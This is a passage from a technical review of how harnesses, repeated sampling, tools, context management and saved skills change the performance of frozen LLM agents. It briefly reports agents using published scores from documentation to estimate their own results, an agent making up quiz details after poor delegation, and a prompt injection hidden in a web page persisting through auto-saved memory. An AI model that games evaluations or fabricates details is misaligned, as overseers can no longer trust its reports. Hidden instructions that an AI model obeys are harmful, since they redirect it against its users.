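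Results for agents are more favorable but harder to interpret. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) reports tests on nine tasks in which agents built simple methods to compare with published ones. Mean scores were 0.90 when the harness kept the best of five attempts, 0.92 with ten rounds of revision and 0.96 when the agent kept revising until its time ran out. However, the agents in the longer runs could also read documentation that usually gave the published score, and in two five-hour runs the agent used such scores to estimate its own result.

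### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers can also raise a score by training the model further with reinforcement learning on problems that have a verifier, which changes the model's weights. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this training lets the model solve new problems or only lets it solve in one attempt what the base model (the version before this training) could already solve given many. If the second view is right, a frozen base model with a verifier and enough attempts can solve the same problems as its retrained successor.

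The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers, to rule out lucky guesses. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid line of reasoning.

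Several newer results on mathematics agree. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 from 37.7% to 54.6%, averaged over six benchmarks, while its pass@64 stayed at 77.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training but right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

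*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the trained model scored 19.8% at k = 1 and its base model scored 10.3%. At k = 256 they scored almost the same, 61.4% and 61.6%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

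Attempts to copy the rest of the gain with simple harness rules made results worse. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks a step, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The benefit evidently came from stopping to check at the right times.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the chance of success per attempt, p, is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can put other problems out of reach. In their runs, continuing training from the fifth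 pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The training method matters too. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a standard method left a model below its base model at k = 512, while a variant that learned only from wrong answers stayed above it.

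More direct evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where the base model keeps failing. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on puzzles about rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rewriting steps into one valid step, which its earlier training hadn't included. However, these levels were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit within the model's output limit, so a harness that let the base model continue in a second call might have closed some of the gap.

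*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large difference on a more practical task, writing formal specifications for programs. Of 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 within 256 attempts that its starting model did not, while the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain, 9.8 points on average pass@256, but this is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone because the method also uses guidance from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves.

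The evidence is weaker for agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the base agent 77. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion, but the trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and six flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On mathematics without tools, both agents solved 84.

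A controlled study suggests why the results differ. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. It did raise pass@128 on longer problems, most reliably when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had already mastered. Model size may also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems, but a 32-billion-weight base model never did.

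Whether reinforcement learning achieves more than repeated attempts seems to depend on the task. On familiar kinds of mathematics, a base model with a few hundred attempts and a verifier does about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks a little beyond the base model's earlier training, reinforcement learning can find solutions that the base model wouldn't find in any realistic number of attempts. Even where reinforcement learning raises only pass@1, the gain is valuable, because the trained model doesn't need a verifier to pick out its correct answers and because small improvements in single-attempt reliability have very large effects on long tasks.

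### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right independently with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability q^n.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
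| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and warns that short tests can make progress look as if it's slowing down when it isn't.

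Another experiment tested how well models carry out a plan that has already been worked out. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn it got some words from the dictionary, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller models were almost perfect on the first turn.

Reliability per step also fell during the run, so the models did worse than q^n predicts. One cause was the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, the models made more errors on later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

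The formula can also be too pessimistic, because agents repair some of their mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a function may see the test fail and fix it two steps later. Such an agent's success depends on the rate of errors it never corrects.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how performance changes with task length on more realistic work. They ran ten models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs, and gave partial credit for finished subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. A harness with added memory did not help any of the ten models on the long tasks.

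### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time-horizon data. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's time horizon, which acts as the half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Under this half-life model, higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. With GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent would reach 80% success on tasks of about 44 minutes and 99% on tasks of about two minutes.

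Ord found that this simple curve fitted the agents' results fairly well, and suggested that long tasks may behave like chains of subtasks in which failing any one subtask fails the whole task. People's success rates fell more slowly than the curve predicts as tasks got longer, which may mean that people are better than agents at recovering from mistakes.

The curve describes average success better than success on individual tasks. If it held for each task, an agent at its horizon would succeed about half the time on every task of that length. METR's results for GPT-5 were instead all-or-nothing on most such tasks. Customer-service tests that Khanal and colleagues cite show the same pattern. GPT-4o completed 61% of the tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have completed about 2% in all eight. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty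 hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, which also conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute.

### Voting at every step

Repetition helps a long task much more when the harness repeats each step than when it reruns the whole task. A vote among the attempts at each step can stop a mistake before it affects later steps. If the harness instead reruns a 1,000-step task at 99% reliability per step, it would need more than 20,000 full attempts on average to get one success, even with a perfect verifier at the end.

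Suppose that three copies of the model answer at each step and the harness follows the majority. If each copy errs 1% of the time, independently, and wrong copies happen to agree, the vote fails when at least two of the three err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 100 steps, the chance of success is then 0.9997^100, or about 97%, compared with 37% without voting.

Now suppose that half of the errors are shared. On 0.5% of steps, something about the step misleads all three copies, and on the rest each copy errs independently 0.5% of the time. The vote removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so it fails on about 0.507% of steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only about 60%. Adding more copies hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number that chance can't exceed 0.995^100, or about 61%. Three copies of one model have the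 same weights and often see the same text, so we should expect them to share some errors, and the more they share, the less voting helps.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-level voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The harness gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made every move correctly.

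The mathematics of a race like this is favorable. If each vote is right with probability q, and all wrong votes agree, the right answer is the first to get d votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^d)

At q = 0.998, a model working without votes would make about 2,100 mistakes in a million moves. With d = 3, the chance of completing all of them without a mistake is about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

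The method depended on cutting the task into tiny pieces that the harness could check by comparing answers. Each call needed only the current position of the disks, the previous move and a fixed rule for choosing the next one. The model's input therefore never included a long history full of its own mistakes, and move 900,000 was no harder than move 9. Each move also had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so the harness could count identical votes without having the right answer. If each call had handled many moves, far fewer answers would have been entirely correct, and the cost of the calls needed to find a reliable winner would have risen exponentially with the number of moves per call.

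The prompt also included the rule for solving the puzzle. The model only had to apply it, which a few lines of code could have done. The experiment is good evidence that a long process can be reliable even when its individual steps aren't, but it doesn't show that a small model can plan a million-step project.

Most long jobs don't divide up this neatly. One of the longest tasks that Khanal and colleagues used was moving a large program from Python 2 to Python 3. In that task, the agent has to work out the steps itself, two correct edits may look completely different, and a bad early decision may not show up until a test fails much later. Voting also requires the model to be right more often than it is wrong at every step. If most copies make the same mistake at one step, adding votes only makes that mistake more likely to win.

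## Tools, interfaces and management of the context

Repeated attempts and votes draw on what the model's weights already contain. A tool can add information the weights lack, such as the result of a calculation or the contents of a company's database, but the frozen model still has to use it properly.

### What a tool adds

Tools let an agent compute exactly, get information that the model's weights lack, act on the world, and receive feedback on what it has done.

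Exact computation matters even for operations as simple as copying a number. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a test of office tasks that require a lot of reading, describes an agent that correctly looked up a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A script that passed the reading straight into the report would have avoided the mistake, but the model has to decide to write the script, write it correctly and understand its output.

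In another LOCA-bench task, the agent compiles a timetable of final exams. The dates are on a course website and in emails, so the model could not have learned them in training. One agent ignored the exam dates in the emails, and its timetable was incomplete. It could have used its tools to find the missing dates, but the model had to know where to look.

A booking tool lets an agent change an airline reservation. To use it, the model must write a properly formed tool call that includes the flights, the passengers and a payment that follows the airline's rules, such as a limit of one travel certificate per reservation. Xu, Wen and Li (2026) found in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* that agents sometimes write the call as ordinary text, in which case the reservation doesn't change.

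Feedback, such as an error message, helps only if the model draws the right conclusion from it. In McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues' *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a small model often called functions without reading their documentation. After an error, it frequently guessed at new parameters instead of reading the documentation.

Suppose a model calls a tool when it should 90% of the time, gives it the right input 90% of the time and reads the result correctly 95% of the time. Even if the tool never fails, the step succeeds only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 77% of the time. Ten such steps in a row would all succeed about 7% of the time.

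Some failures that seem to be the model's have a trivial cause outside the model. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 initially scored 93 out of 100 on programming tasks. Its score on the same output rose to 99 when the researchers supplied numpy, a standard numerical library that had been missing.

A tool that sends questions to a stronger model differs from other tools because it effectively changes the backing model. That change can make a large difference. In the same experiments, Opus 5.5 completed 148 of 160 workflow tasks, while a cheaper model completed 82.

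### The interface between model and environment

A harness designer also chooses which commands each tool offers the model, how much output they return and what the error messages contain. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, helped make these choices a research subject. Its developers designed commands for a language model to navigate a code base, edit files and run programs. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) summarizes the work as showing that the choice of commands and feedback can materially affect performance.

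Xu and colleagues applied the idea to seven sets of tasks with fixed rules, including household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping, database queries and customer service for an airline. They point out that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, completed only 43% of the tasks in ALFWorld but solved 74% of the problems from a mathematics competition, so weak reasoning seems an unlikely explanation for its failures in ALFWorld. When they examined the failures of a related model, Qwen3-4B, they found that many occurred because the model wrote actions in a form that the environment couldn't execute, misunderstood what a tool was for, or kept repeating a step that had already failed.

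Their harness intervenes at four points:

- Before the task starts, it adds missing rules to the tool descriptions. For example, it tells the model to leave the budget out of a product search.
- It gives the model a short written procedure that suits the task.
- When the model outputs an action, the harness repairs obvious slips, such as missing quotation marks around a column name, and blocks actions that are certain to fail.
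- After each action, it looks for loops or lack of progress and suggests a way out.

Codex wrote most of the harness by reading transcripts of Qwen3-4B's attempts at training tasks. The researchers then stopped changing the harness and tested it on new tasks, with Qwen3-4B and 17 other models. The harness improved results in 116 of the 126 combinations of model and task set, by an average of 88.5%.

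That figure is a relative gain, which is the increase divided by the starting score. A low starting score can make it enormous, as four of the ALFWorld results show:

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 0.9% | 11.9% | 11.0 | 1,200% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.5% | 88.1% | 71.6 | 433% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 91.7% | 34.9 | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 89.9% | −0.9 | −1% |

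The 1,200% gain is a rise from one solved task to 13, out of 109. Three ALFWorld results with starting scores below 6% account for about a third of the 88.5% average gain. The median gain, calculated from the full results, is about 25%. The average score over the seven task sets rose 14.5 percentage points, from 45.3% to 59.8%, still a large improvement for models whose weights did not change.

The gain depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-4B gained about 30 points on average, whereas the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B gained less than 3. Some of the larger model's scores were already too high to rise much, but it gained only 7.5 points even in online shopping, where it started at 38.5%. Stronger models may already infer much of what this harness supplies.

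In ALFWorld, the harness also tracked where the agent had been and what it was carrying, proposed next actions, and could force the final action when the agent was running out of steps. The higher scores therefore partly reflect ordinary code. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to environments with stable rules, since a designer can't write such checks for an open-ended job whose tools and goals keep changing.

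### Deciding what the model sees

As an agent works, its history grows, and the harness has to decide how much of it to send to the model. The history may outgrow the context window, and models often use long inputs less reliably even when they fit. LOCA-bench measures the combined effect by keeping 15 tasks the same while adding material to the environment. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, completed 96% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material, 34% with 128,000 and 14.7% with 256,000. Scores fell partly because the harness dropped the oldest text once a run exceeded the model's 200,000-token window.

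Harnesses commonly trim the history by deleting old text, such as tool results, or have a model summarize it. They can also use isolated sub-calls, in which a fresh call of the model gets only the text it needs for one job.

McClendon and colleagues combined summaries with isolated sub-calls on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks across nine connected apps with 457 API functions. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on a single graphics card. When the agent failed, it had often called a function with the wrong parameters, used up its context on failed guesses, lost the login credentials it had obtained earlier and started looking for them again.

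The new harness used the same frozen model in three roles. The main agent wrote the code for each action. When the history passed about 6,000 tokens, a summarizer condensed the middle of it but copied credentials and other essential data word for word. A corrector then revised the agent's code. It received the code, the relevant documentation and, if the last step had failed, the latest result. It did not receive the history, so the agent's earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it.

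The researchers tested two versions of the model. At full precision, with a 12,000-token window, it completed 9 of 168 tasks (5.4%) before the change and 15 (8.9%) after. With its weights compressed to 4 bits, which made room for a window of about 32,000 tokens, it completed 5 (3.0%) before and 10 (5.9%) after. Both versions improved, but the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the gain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (for the full-precision model, 2.8–9.9% before and 5.5–14.2% after).

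At full precision, the agent solved more of the easiest third of the tasks but still none of the harder ones. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes invented credentials because the real ones were in the history it had no access to.

The change in the kinds of failure is more informative. In the compressed version, wrong parameters caused 15 failures, down from 29, while poor reasoning or planning caused 54, up from 43. McClendon and colleagues think the harness removed mechanical errors that had hidden how weak the model was at planning. That is plausible, though GPT-4o assigned the categories and no person checked them.

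McClendon and colleagues may also have started from an unusually low baseline. They cite another team's finding that Qwen3-8B, without any added memory, averaged 15% on the same benchmark over four runs per task. They attribute the difference to the scoring protocol, but an average over four runs estimates the same success rate as a single run. The other team's agent therefore probably did better without the three roles than theirs did with them.

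Zeng and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on larger models, with 128,000 tokens of material in the environment:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Summarize the history | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Show the model how much context remains | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
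| Let the model keep notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

With only 75 test cases per length, differences of a few points mean little. Calling tools from code gave the clearest gain, about 9 points or more for each of the three models. The model writes a program that calls the tools, processes their output and returns only the final result, so the intermediate output never enters the context.

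In one task, an agent had to find certain products in a shop that stocked more than 200. Using ordinary tool calls, it fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, as if those were the whole catalog. A program can instead loop through every page and return only the matches, but the model still has to infer that there may be more pages and write the loop.

### When additions make an agent worse

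Zeng and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Agent, a richer framework from Anthropic that includes summarization, search and subagents (separate calls to the model that each handle part of the job). The model scored 26.7% there, down from 34.0% in the plain loop. When it instead called tools from code, it scored 40.0% with the researchers' implementation and 49.3% with Anthropic's.

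The fall of 7.3 points could be chance in a sample this small, but the transcripts suggest that poor delegation caused it. An isolated sub-call saves context only if the model gives it what it needs to do its task. On tasks involving a course website, the model launched many subagents to collect information without giving them the tools to reach it. It then had to start again with much of its context used up, and eventually made up some of the quiz and assignment details.

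*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a more systematic test of five common harness components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a paragraph of instructions in the prompt. Liu tested all 32 (2⁵) combinations of these components, from none to all five, with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA. The score was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

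Liu then repeated the most important comparisons ten times with different random seeds. Tool use alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for all five components together, and scored higher in eight of the ten repetitions. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The components also affected one another. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the average to 0.215, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.193, but adding both gave 0.220. A designer who tests components one at a time can therefore misjudge how they work together. The best combination varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection reached 43% accuracy, compared with 22% for tool use alone and 24% for all five components.

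Liu also reports that in every setting tested, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set. This is weak evidence against the full set, because if all 32 combinations were equally good, the full set would come first only about 3% of the time. The ten repetitions on HotpotQA avoid most of this problem.

The harm appears to shrink as models improve. With Llama-3.1-70B, the full set scored 0.372, about the same as tool use alone (0.369), though tool use with reflection reached 0.441. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full set scored 0.398 and tool use alone 0.396. Liu's agents could take only four steps, which left little opportunity for planning or memory to help, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

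### Guidance without new facts or tools

If stronger models need less help, a capable model with general tools and a full task description might perform close to its best. Rodionov tested agents built on Codex with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover.

Two versions of the agent were identical except that one had an instruction encouraging the model to stop and report when it met difficulty or uncertainty. No person read the reports. A script resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary. The version without the instruction could receive the same reminder.

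The new instruction raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four configurations. This score is higher when an agent finishes games in fewer actions relative to people. The instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, scores changed only slightly, some up and some down.

The general agent still did worse than one that Rodionov had built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialized agent's harness prescribed how to organize the work and when to restart a game, but the agent had no extra information about the rules or solutions. Rodionov then changed the general agent so that a script, rather than the model, restarted the game whenever the agent lost. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap, even though the agent's task description had already explained the convention of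 restarting after a loss.

Giving a model more information sometimes lowered its score. GPT-5.5 scored lower on the target maze when it first played seven tutorial mazes, with either version of the instructions and at both effort levels. GPT-5.6-sol benefited from the tutorials at the lower of its two effort levels, but the effects at the higher level were small and mixed.

These models could therefore do better on the games with the facts and general-purpose tools they already had. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, even when the agent has everything it needs to succeed. The experiments don't establish how much of the improvement came from better use of information, because achieving the higher scores also took more tokens. An agent that stops, receives a reminder and resumes may do better partly because it works for longer, and Rodionov did not compare the versions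 at equal token use.

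## Memory and written skills

A reminder or a clearer tool description helps an agent with its current task. To improve from one task to the next, an agent with a frozen model has to save information and read it later. Two projects from 2023 established this idea. In Reflexion, an agent wrote a short critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved working programs in a searchable library and reused them.

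Agents now often save what they learn as a skill, a stored text or program for doing one kind of task. In Anthropic's widely used format, a skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a one-line description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, with a median instruction file of roughly 1,200 tokens. Agents also keep looser notes; according to AAIF's *Agent memory*, Claude Code reads a file of instructions written by people and can add its own notes about corrections and preferences.

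### The read, act and write cycle

The agent in *Memento-Skills* starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and running terminal commands. It then works through a set of training questions, repeating this cycle:

1. **Read.** The harness adds tips from earlier failures to the question, and a router (a small, separately trained neural network) picks the most relevant skill. If no skill fits, the model can write one.
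2. **Act.** The frozen model follows the skill's instructions and produces an answer.
3. **Get feedback.** A language model acting as judge compares the answer with the correct one.
4. **Write.** The harness updates the skill's success rate. After a wrong answer, the model writes a general tip, works out which skill was most responsible and rewrites that skill's files. If the skill has failed too often, the model designs a replacement.
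5. **Check.** The model invents a test for the revised skill, and the harness restores the old version if the new one fails. The agent then tries the question again, up to three times.

Suppose the agent takes a figure from an outdated edition of a report. The revised skill might include an instruction to check the publication date first, which could help with any later question about published statistics.

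The project tested this with Gemini-3.1-Flash on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and other tools, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has difficult academic questions in eight subject areas. The comparison agent had the same retrieval and feedback but could not revise its skills or add new ones.

| | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 788 |
| Skills after training | 41 | 235 |
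| New test questions | 65 | 342 |
| Test score without skill revision | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Test score with skill revision | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about 71 questions, far too many to attribute to chance. The agent often reused a skill it had refined on one biology question to answer another. The GAIA gain is only about nine questions and is harder to attribute to learning. The agent never used most of the skills it had improved in training during the test, because no test question was similar enough.

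Training scores rose even more, from 65.1% to 91.6% on GAIA, but in training the agent retried the same questions with a judge that had the answers. Outside a benchmark, an agent rarely has an answer key for finding which skills need work.

### Skills written by people and by models

SkillsBench has 87 practical tasks with automatic tests. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on them, with and without skills written by people. The skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

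One task was to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Agents succeeded 1.9% of the time without the skill and 68.5% with it, because the skill named the standard statistical method and the functions that carry it out. The models could evidently apply the method but seldom used it unprompted. Skills could also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with them, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 scored without them (32.7%).

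The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill helps. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The skills also came from the top quarter by quality. Even so, skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, for example by leading agents to use a more complicated method than the task needed.

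Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills. One session of the model read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills by the model | Skills by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
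| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. The researchers found several causes in a small sample of transcripts. In the Claude Code runs, writing the skills sometimes used up the attempt before the agent had solved anything. In the other two harnesses, the agent never opened its skills in 10 of the 12 attempts examined. But an unread skill can't lower a score below the baseline, so the drops of more than 11 points in those two harnesses remain partly unexplained.

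Other measurements show much less harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of SkillsBench. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three newer combinations on 207 tasks from SkillsBench and two similar benchmarks. Skills that the models wrote before any attempt changed the number of solved tasks by between −2 and +5. Such first drafts seem to help little, but they may do less harm than the table suggests.

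Feedback made the skills far more useful. Tan and colleagues let each model revise a failed skill up to five times and reran the task after each revision. The number of solved tasks rose from 90 to 143 with GPT-5.5, from 90 to 146 with Opus 4.8, and from 71 to 134 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Their method helps the model tell whether an instruction was wrong or the agent didn't follow it. In their example, a skill tells the agent to settle a total in dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides that no conversion is necessary and fails. The instruction was right, so the revision keeps it and adds that it applies even when all the orders share one currency. To find such cases, a separate model call labels each instruction as followed, not followed or never relevant. Without these labels, GPT-5.5 recovered about 19 of its failed SkillsBench tasks instead of 24.

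However, the agent revised each skill on the same task that Tan and colleagues used to score it, and stopped at the first success. Even if the revisions did nothing, an agent with a 20% chance per attempt would succeed within five more attempts about 67% of the time. Luck can't explain the whole result, because SkillRevise, an earlier method with the same five-round limit, solved 18 to 29 fewer tasks. But unlike the Memento-Skills test, the experiment doesn't show that the revised skills would help with a new task.

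### The limits of written memory

Everything an agent saves has to pass through the context window before it can affect the model. A window of 200,000 tokens would hold only about 165 skills of median length, with no room for the task. Adding more text can also reduce the benefit. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks that came with one to three skills, and by 10 points on tasks with four or more. They rose by less than one point on the five tasks with the longest instructions. However, the harness discarded the oldest text beyond 8,000 tokens, so long skills might do better with a larger window.

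Since a large library won't fit, the harness has to choose from it and can choose badly. In a test on 140 artificial requests, the Memento-Skills router ranked the right skill first 60% of the time and in the top ten 90% of the time. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, using a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance was best when the agents had to load the right skills. It dropped substantially when they could decide for themselves, and again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills.

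When a model writes its own lessons, a wrong lesson can be worse than none because the agent repeats the mistake every time it reads the lesson. In a SkillsBench task on measuring vital signs by radar, the skill written by people included a cross-check on the result. The model's version left it out, and its test for implausible readings was too loose to catch the one it produced. In another task, a model stated as fact in its skill that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and both attempts that used the skill reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the unit was at least open to doubt.

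Lessons can also come from an attacker. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) points out that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page normally disappears when the session ends, but can affect later sessions if the harness saves it automatically.

Some abilities are also hard to put into words. Xu and colleagues cite a classic finding that physics novices group problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts group them by principle, such as conservation of energy. A note can state the principle, but seeing where it applies usually takes practice. The "Wait" rule described earlier failed for a similar reason, because it could not specify the right times to stop and check.

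### Where memory helped and where it didn't

Memory is most clearly useful when it supplies information the model could not have worked out. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 12 writing tasks of several kinds. A second model scored each text against hidden criteria, some of which rewarded an unusual style, and gave feedback. Sonnet saved general advice in files and chose which files to read before each new task. On the last task of each kind it averaged 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for the same model without feedback or memory. The test was small and measured the combined effect of feedback and memory.

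Khanal and colleagues found that added memory did not help any of ten open-weight models on long tasks. The memory was a notepad that the agent could write in at any time, and the harness inserted its contents into every later prompt. The comparison harness was a plain ReAct loop without the notepad.

Khanal and colleagues compared average scores on tasks that take a person more than half an hour, and counted six models as hurt and four as unaffected. The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, since they counted a loss of about 0.03 as harm for two models and as neutral for a third. The largest losses are clear enough, though, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.71 to 0.58.

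Their explanation is that writing notes used up steps and the growing notepad took up space in the context. The notes may also have added little, because the prompt already contained the history of the task. Since the notepad started empty on every task, the experiment is evidence against one way of keeping notes during a task, but it didn't test whether agents can learn from one task to the next.

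In *MAPLE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did test that with agents that operate a phone. After every action, the model compares the new screen with what it had predicted and writes a general fact, such as that a gear icon opens the settings menu. The harness saves new facts in a "playbook" and retrieves them when the agent has a similar goal and the screen contains similar elements. The playbook was empty at the start of each benchmark and grew as the agent went through the tasks once.

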